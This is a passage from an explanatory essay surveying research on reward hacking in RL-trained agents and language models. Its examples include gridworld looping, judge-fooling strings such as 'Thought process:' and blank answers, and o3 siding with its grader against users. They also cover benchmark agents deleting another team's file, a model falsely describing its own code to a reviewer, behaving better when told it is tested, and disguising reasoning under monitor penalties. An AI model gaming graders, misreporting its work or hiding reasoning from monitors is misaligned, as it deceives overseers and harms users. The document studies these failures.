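The same group then added a human prior in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022). They first trained a policy to imitate human players, then trained agents to maximize the game's score minus a KL penalty for moving away from that policy. RLHF uses the same kind of penalty, but with a model trained on human text instead of human moves. In a tournament of 200 games with 62 people, the two agents trained this way had higher average scores than everyone else who played more than two games.

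The two projects used the same game rules but different training algorithms. The human prior led to one of several good styles of play. The prior would probably matter less in a game like hide-and-seek, where fewer strategies score well.

### Language models in gridworlds

If a human prior keeps exploits human-like, a language model in one of the old environments should behave differently from an agent that started at random. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) tested this with AI Safety Gridworlds, tiny games that DeepMind researchers designed in 2017 to reveal unsafe behaviour. Each game has a visible score and a hidden one that measures what the designers wanted. The models received each board as text and chose a move.

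Boat Race is a small version of the CoastRunners problem. The agent is supposed to travel around a ring of cells, and it earns points for entering arrow-marked tiles in the right direction. Without any training on the game, GPT-5-mini repeatedly stepped onto an arrow tile and back off it, much like the boat in CoastRunners. It wrote in its reasoning that it had been going back and forth, but it continued. Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps.

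The researchers then trained four Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the visible score. Before training, all four did badly on both scores. Afterwards, they moved back and forth over one tile. The two larger models earned about 22 points on the visible score and about 0 on the hidden one.

Looping earned no more reward than racing properly, and Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned 24 visible points by completing laps. Because the two strategies earned close to the same reward, the one the policy happened to try first won out, and reinforcement then increased its lead, as Barzdukas and colleagues' result would predict. Çağatan and Zhao attribute the looping to the models' initial competence, arguing that a model that can already read the board heads for the nearest reward and never samples a full lap. Prompts that encouraged exploration delayed the looping but didn't prevent it, and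 finer-grained credit for individual moves made no difference.

I would not put all of it down to competence, because chance favours the loop as well.

A random agent with four possible moves completes one cycle of the loop with probability 1 in 16. A lap of eight cells requires eight correct moves in a row, which has a probability of 1 in 65,536. An agent with no prior would probably find the loop first too.

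Island Navigation produced another exploit like the older ones found in simulators. Each step took away a point, and falling into the water ended the game. The smaller models learned to head for the water, since dying quickly lost fewer points than wandering. The researchers suspect the models mistook the water for the goal.

These results limit the claim that a human prior makes exploits look human. In a gridworld, a model chooses among a handful of moves, most of which any agent would try, so the prior has little influence and the environment mostly determines what the exploit looks like.

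One weakness of the comparison is that the prompts didn't include the intended task. When the researchers told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9 to 22. Dubey and colleagues found that people also wander about in games that give them no clues, so some of the models' behaviour may be confusion.

### Models that reason about their graders

The Q\*bert agent had no concept of a score and repeated what had worked. A language model's training text covers exams, software tests and the training of language models, so the model can infer what its judge probably rewards and aim for that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking and defines it as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards.

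Reward-seeking is hard to detect because it produces the same behaviour as trying to do the task whenever the grader rewards the task. Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI therefore changed the models' beliefs by fine-tuning two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded completing tasks and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The researchers avoided stating the preferences in a prompt because a capable model might recognise the test and adjust its behaviour, and some did.

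They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during reinforcement learning for capabilities, before any safety training. In one task, the model could finish only by breaking a promise of honesty to its supervisor. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded completion, but only 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

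Both sets of documents also made the early version break its promise much less often than before, perhaps because they all discussed honesty. The gap between the two copies is therefore more informative than either copy's rate alone, and it grew from 16 points to 78 during training.

A similar trend appeared in 14 coding evaluations, where the preferences were about trivial matters such as single or double quotation marks. During training, the model sided more and more with the grader against users and developers. When the documents described conflicting preferences between two other parties, its behaviour changed comparatively little. The strength of the trend varied between evaluations.

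The models sometimes reasoned explicitly about their graders. In one transcript, a user asked for an odd number, but attached data showed that the grader rewarded even ones, and the model chose to satisfy the grader. Højmark and colleagues picked such examples for their clarity. On evaluations designed to reveal the behaviour, two versions of o3 wrote about their graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%, so they sometimes took these actions without mentioning the grader in their written reasoning.

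Reward-seeking changes how researchers should use exposure, because they can measure propensity and false-positive rate separately only if the policy behaves the same way whichever judge it faces. The late version of o3 broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed that the grader would reward doing so, compared with 48% when averaged over both beliefs about the grader. For a model like this, a propensity measured without reference to the judge would greatly understate how often it attempts the exploits that the judge rewards.

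It also changes the role of the prior. Pretraining probably supplied the concept of a grader, but the increase during o3's training suggests that reinforcement learning taught the model to act on it. Training another OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat had a similar effect. Its behaviour shifted towards the grader's supposed preference by an average of 33 percentage points before that training and 86 after it. Like a student who studies the examiner instead of the subject, a model that has learned this strategy can find a flaw by thinking about how someone would have written the test, without stumbling on it first.

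### Cheating in the newest models

The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test as 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. The test counts three things as cheating: tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space on a shared system and deleted a large file that another team was still using.

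| Model | Runs with cheating (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8 |

The figures for the Claude models and Grok come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the tracker. Since the benchmark counts every kind of cheating, these rates are upper limits on test tampering in its scenarios. The best models tamper with tests in at most about one run in a hundred there. The rates vary so much between models that pretraining on human text can't by itself determine how often a model cheats.

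Low rates on one benchmark may not carry over to another. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time across a different set of environments, and Opus 5.5 about 30%. In one environment built to tempt it, Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began with a line saying the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line lowered the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and peralice calls it very tentative, but a model that behaves better when it knows it is being tested will look safer in tests than it is.

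One case from the same runs belongs in both columns of the table of starts and judges, because the model tried to get its code past a program and its description of that code nearly got past a person. An automated grader had marked some of Fable 5.2's solutions as cheating. At first peralice thought the grader was wrong, because the model's account of its work sounded honest. But the account was false. The model had described its solutions as using slightly different numbers from the ones in its code, and the difference was large enough to matter.

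## When language models find strange exploits

Pretrained models sometimes cheat in very human ways, such as giving a false account of their own work that nearly gets past a reviewer. But they have also earned reward with misspelt slang, blank answers and excessive mentions of goblins, which should not happen if models that start from human text simply cheat the way people do. Each of these strange exploits contradicts at least one of the explanation's three claims, about the prior, the KL penalty and the judge.

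### Drift under weak restraint

In *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained a language model to summarise Reddit posts against a reward model, and varied how far the policy could move from the original model. People preferred the new summaries after light optimisation, but as optimisation continued, they liked the summaries less and less while the reward model's scores kept rising.

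One of the over-optimised summaries opens "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby" and continues in that style. Nobody would write a summary like this, but the slang and the habit of giving one's age come from Reddit, and the summary still conveys roughly what the post was about. These elements came from the prior, but the restraint was too weak to stop the policy from combining them in a way people don't. The reward model kept scoring the result highly after people had stopped liking it.

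Three years earlier, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) had reported language drift in *Deal or No Deal?*. They trained negotiating agents on 5,808 conversations in which people divided up books, hats and balls, then used reinforcement learning to reward an agent for the value of the items it obtained. When they updated both agents in a pair, their language moved away from English. The best-known line from Facebook's experiments is "balls have zero to me to me to me to me". Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, told Fast Company that nothing rewarded the agents for sticking to English, and suggested that repeating a word could be a way of counting.

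The researchers therefore trained one agent against a frozen partner that had learned only from the human conversations. This agent learned a common human bargaining tactic. It sometimes feigned interest in an item that was worthless to it so that it could later concede it.

Both set-ups started from human conversations and rewarded the same thing, so the partner probably caused the difference. A frozen partner responds to English as people write it, so an agent has to use English to bargain with it, while a partner that learns at the same time can adapt to almost any wording. The repetition may not even count as an exploit, since the agents were still bargaining, but starting from human conversations clearly did not keep them writing like people.

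### "Thought process:" and the empty answer

In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe a training run that collapsed. They trained the pretrained model Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions, sampling four answers to each. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, compared each answer with a reference and returned yes or no. During the run, the answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and the KL divergence rose sharply.

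Afterwards the researchers gave the policy 5,000 new questions. In 94.26% of its responses it wrote only "Thought Process:" and in another 3% it wrote only "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge marked about 90% of the responses correct.

The words themselves are perfectly human. People and chatbots put such phrases above worked answers all the time, so the only unusual thing the policy had to do was stop early. That makes the exploit cheap. Suppose the starting policy would write the bare phrase once in a million responses. A policy that always wrote it would have drifted 13.8 nats. Zhao and colleagues began with a penalty weight of 0.01, which turns 13.8 nats into a charge of 0.14, while an accepted answer earns 1. A weight of 0.1 would have raised the charge to 1.4, more than any answer could earn. (They also normalised the rewards, so the actual exchange rate was somewhat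 different.)

A person would not recognise the reason this exploit works. Zhao and colleagues suspect that large judge models solve the problem themselves and then compare the reference with their own solution, mostly ignoring the response. To test this, they removed the question from the judge's prompt. Across ten strings of this type, the judge's average false-positive rate fell from 87.6% to zero on school arithmetic and from 78.7% to 2.8% on harder maths. On open-ended questions it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, so the hypothesis can't fully explain the exploit. With the question left in, the same judge accepted a single blank space as the answer to 89% of the arithmetic problems, which even a tired teacher would be unlikely to do.

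Yet on ordinary answers this judge behaves much like a person. Its verdicts on 500 of them agreed with those of human annotators at a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. But reward training can move the policy towards unusual replies that the judge doesn't assess as a person would, and its agreement with annotators on ordinary answers doesn't show how it will judge those.

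Blank answers have also come to dominate whole training runs. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary of *AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2026), a policy trained on maths problems against a yes-or-no judge collapsed in 5 of 10 runs. In most of these, it settled on empty outputs within about 170 steps. Of the responses the judge wrongly accepted, 88% were empty.

An empty output is an exploit that involves almost no persuasion, yet it stays fairly close to the starting policy because the model only has to produce the end-of-response marker first. That takes one unlikely choice, whereas 50 tokens of gibberish take 50. If the starting model stops immediately in one response out of 10,000, doing so every time means a drift of 9.2 nats, compared with 100 nats for the gibberish in the earlier worked example. Cohen and colleagues' silent teacher stayed close to its starting policy for much the same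 reason.

Finding such a reply still takes some luck, which may be why half of the runs didn't find one. It also depends on the starting policy. Lyu and colleagues ran their policy without planted patterns against a judge that accepted a lone opening brace on 63% of problems and "Thought process:" on 61%. Only five of the policy's 76,800 responses matched any of their 14 families of fake answer, and it exploited none of them.

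This run had no KL penalty, while Zhao and colleagues' run collapsed despite a light one, so the penalty can't explain the contrast. The starting policies are a more likely explanation. Lyu and colleagues used an instruction-tuned model, while Zhao and colleagues used a plain pretrained one, which probably produces more unfinished and misplaced text. These cases are therefore consistent with the claim about the prior, but they show that a language-model judge won't react to everything as a person would.

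Developers can repair particular faults in a judge. Zhao and colleagues cut 20,000 model-written solutions down to their first sentence, labelled them all as wrong and added them to a judge's training data. The new judges almost never accepted such sentences, though nobody has yet trained a policy against those judges. Li and colleagues did train policies against a repaired judge. After they fine-tuned the judge on strings it had wrongly accepted, the average number of wrongly accepted responses in a run fell from 655 to 42, and none of the eight collapses they had seen on two datasets recurred. But a new search found other strings that the repaired judges accepted between 8.75% and 31% of the time.

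Newer models do not always make safer judges. In Lyu and colleagues' tests, Qwen3.8-27B accepted "Thought process:" on 1.5% of problems and almost nothing else on their list. Qwen3.6-35B accepted that phrase on 3.2% of problems, but it accepted a lone opening brace on 84.7%. A lone brace doesn't even look like human writing, except perhaps as a fragment of code.

### Stock phrases

Collapsed runs don't show how common such oddities are in ordinary preference training. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) looked for both odd tokens and clichés in the same set of models.

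The researchers mainly studied lying. Each prompt contained an awkward fact, such as a data breach, which the model could disclose or hide. A lie detector used the model's internal activations to flag suspicious answers. They simulated a careful labeller, who judged the flagged answers and chose the lie over the truth about 12% of the time, and a careless one, who judged the rest and chose the lie about 73% of the time. They trained a reward model on these choices, then used reinforcement learning to train Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen models with 0.6 to 32 billion.

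To look for exploits, Hollinsworth and colleagues had GPT-4o score batches of responses from 0 to 1 on two measures. The first was token artefacts, such as repeated tokens, strange punctuation or nonsense, and the second was templated style, such as openings that were always the same. They report only the average of the two scores, which mostly stayed below 0.35 and was higher for small models, at 0.25 for the smallest Llama and 0.30 for the smallest Qwen.

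GPT-4o's written summaries distinguish the two more clearly than the scores do. In the Llama models, GPT-4o found few token artefacts but many answers that opened with "Certainly" or closed by offering additional information. The smallest Qwen model began nearly every response with "Unfortunately", followed by "I must inform you" or "I must disclose", and then "However". It also lapsed occasionally, as when it ended a confession about a data breach with "The rest proceeds as usual."

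In these models, stock phrases were clearly more common than broken text. A working KL penalty would be expected to produce this result, and the researchers used one, continuously adjusting its weight to hold the divergence near 0.15. They chose that target partly to avoid reward hacking. The study therefore provides little evidence about what the same models would write under a weaker penalty. It also relies on one language model's assessment of the responses.

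The human-sounding phrases can't have persuaded the simulated labellers, which were formulas based only on whether an answer was true and whether the detector had flagged it. But the reward model received the wording as input and may have learned a shortcut from it. When the detector was good, true answers usually won, and true answers in this dataset tend to contain bad news, so "I must disclose" would be a useful sign of a winning answer. Many of the small Qwen model's templated responses were in fact truthful.

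In one of the paper's examples, the model opened its reply with "Unfortunately, no. I must disclose" even before reinforcement learning. The trained model repeated that reply word for word and added a sentence demanding immediate action. Since the phrase came from the original model, reinforcement learning only had to make it more frequent.

A policy can get substantial reward for its wording. Gupta and Joshi report a study in which researchers trained a policy against a model that scored each step of the policy's reasoning. When the researchers rephrased the trained policy's responses, 43% of the gain in reward disappeared.

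### Goblins

ChatGPT provides the most fully documented case of a habit growing without persuading anyone. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models began to fill their metaphors with goblins, gremlins and other creatures. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find the increase alarming at the time.

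GPT-5.4 brought a bigger increase, and this time the company found a clue to the cause. Many of the creatures appeared in responses to users who had selected an optional "Nerdy" personality, whose instructions asked for playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, so these mentions were about 78 times as common per response with the personality as without it.

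The instructions could explain some of that, but not why mentions of goblins kept increasing from one model to the next. OpenAI compared reinforcement learning responses that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same tasks that contained neither word. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style was higher for the responses with those words in 76.2% of the datasets.

Mentioning a goblin doesn't make an answer more convincing, and before the investigation users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. Still, OpenAI grants that a single "little goblin" could be charming, and a person rating one such answer might well have given it a good mark. The problem shows up only across thousands of answers, so a judge that scores them one at a time can't detect it. The same is true of "Unfortunately", and of the policy in Wen and colleagues' study that answered "B" almost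 every time. A KL penalty helps little because one unusual word adds only a few nats to an answer's KL divergence.

Training rewarded the habit only under the Nerdy instructions, but mentions of goblins increased by nearly the same proportion without them. OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which rewarded responses contain the tic, developers reuse some of those responses as fine-tuning data, and the next model produces the tic more readily. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many mentions of goblins and gremlins. Further investigation identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as part of the same tic, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

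OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. Although it never had a Nerdy personality, it mentioned the creatures even more than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI had to add an instruction against mentioning them to Codex, its coding tool.

In this case the problem is the prior. GPT-5.5 learned partly from the output of models that reward training had already changed, so a habit could be common in its starting policy even if it is uncommon among people. If a developer measures the KL penalty against such a policy, the penalty makes the goblins harder to train away.

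### Reasoning that no judge reads

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and in RLVR the checker often scores only the final answer. DeepSeek trained a pretrained model in roughly this way, rewarding it for correct answers and for putting its reasoning and answer in the right places. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the model became much better at maths, but its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. For a later model, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly lowered performance.

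*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) includes reasoning from OpenAI's o3 in which words such as "disclaim", "overshadow" and "illusions" appear repeatedly with no clear meaning. In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025), Jose examined 14 reasoning models and found that most of them, though not the Claude models, produced illegible reasoning followed by a readable answer. The reasoning was less legible on harder questions.

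Researchers don't know whether the illegible text helps the model answer correctly. When Jose made a model use only the legible parts of its reasoning, accuracy fell by 53%. But when he sampled several attempts at the same question, the more legible ones were no more or less likely to be right.

One possible explanation is that a policy gradient reinforces every token in a successful response, including those that didn't contribute to the success. A stray word that appears in a few early successes can therefore spread, and when no judge reads the reasoning, only a KL penalty discourages it. This is drift rather than an exploit, because the answers are correct. A person can read the answer, which developers also train for readability, but often can't read the reasoning that the same network wrote before it.

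In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues found that penalising a model for writing down plans to cheat encourages it to disguise its reasoning. Google describes a similar effect in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026). After a penalty for shortcuts was mistakenly applied to a model's written reasoning, the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

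### Image generators

Image generators also start by learning from pictures that people took or made. A typical one makes a picture by removing random noise over many steps. To apply reinforcement learning, engineers treat each step as an action and score only the finished picture.

In *GARDO*, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) rewarded an image model when text-reading software could read the words requested in the prompt, such as the name on a shopfront. An existing training method increased the reward but produced unrealistic, noisy images with blurred backgrounds and visual artefacts. Earlier researchers had seen image models exploit other reward models by producing extremely saturated colours.

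A person would reject such a picture at a glance, but the software checks only the lettering. The claim about the judge fails most clearly here, because this judge was never meant to have human taste. But this is one example that He and colleagues picked to motivate their method, so it doesn't show how often artefacts appear.

The prior may also restrain an image model less than a language model. Almost every token is a piece of something people write, so even a badly chosen one is recognisable. An image model can shift every pixel slightly at every step. It also starts from noise, so a noisy picture may be only a little less finished than a clean one.

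The optimum under a KL penalty has the same formula for images as for text, and so does the trade-off. In a toy problem with several separate clusters of high-reward outputs, He and colleagues found that a strong penalty kept the reward from rising, while a weak one led the model to abandon some of the clusters. They therefore apply the penalty only to suspicious pictures. Let $w$ be the share of a batch that a picture outscores on a given measure. Its suspicion score is

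$$U(x) = w_{\text{proxy}}(x) - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(w_1(x) + w_2(x)\right)$$

where the last two terms come from separate models of aesthetic quality and human preference, which play no other part in the reward. A picture that outscores 95% of its batch on legibility but only 20% and 30% on the other measures gets 0.70. He and colleagues report that penalising roughly the most suspicious 10% is enough to prevent the exploits.

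Using several judges works if an artefact fools one judge and not the others. Flattery would probably go undetected, since judges trained on human preferences tend to favour it. Language-model judges also share stranger weaknesses. The phrase "Thought process:" fooled models from several companies, and Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading judges made such similar mistakes that together they were worth about two independent votes.

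### When the human look should fade

Several of these cases involved a weak penalty, but a weak penalty isn't enough to produce gibberish on its own. With a weight of 0.01, one extra unit of reward offsets 100 nats, the entire handicap of the 50-token gibberish in the earlier example. But the policy would still have to sample that gibberish, and it practically never would. The strange outputs that did appear were either very short or reachable through a series of small changes that each raised the reward a little. Odd exploits are therefore most likely where a strange reply is only one or two unlikely choices away, or where a graded reward rises with each step towards it. Heavy-tailed rewards would make the problem worse, because the reward for a very rare reply could then offset the penalty for almost any drift.

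A strange exploit also needs a judge that rewards it. An automated judge trained only on normal answers predicts poorly how people would react to abnormal ones, and a policy may find more abnormal answers the longer it trains. Human raters who read whole responses would have stopped the blank pages and the blurred shopfronts immediately, but they would have taken much longer to stop the goblins.

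Language should also drift when the judge changes along with the policy, as it did for the negotiating agents. Some researchers train models without an answer key by treating the policy's own most common answer as correct. Gupta and Joshi describe a run like this in which the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps while the reward kept rising. Freezing the judge does not always prevent exploitation. In another study, a policy learned to exploit a frozen measure of its own confidence by around step 100. Lewis and colleagues' frozen partner kept the language human because it had learned from people and the agent had to reach a deal with it.

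Agents that write messages to one another are in a similar position to those negotiators if nothing rewards plain English. The same is true of models whose reasoning no one scores. Either kind of text can become strange even when the policy does exactly what its designers wanted.

Repeated rounds of training can have the same effect more slowly. He et al. periodically replace their reference model with a recent version of the policy, so that the penalty doesn't hold back learning. Companies do something similar when they train a new model on an old one's responses. Each round may stay close to the last while the series moves away from human text. A developer who measures drift only against the previous release would miss this. They could catch some of it by also checking how probable the new model's answers are under a model pretrained before chatbots existed.
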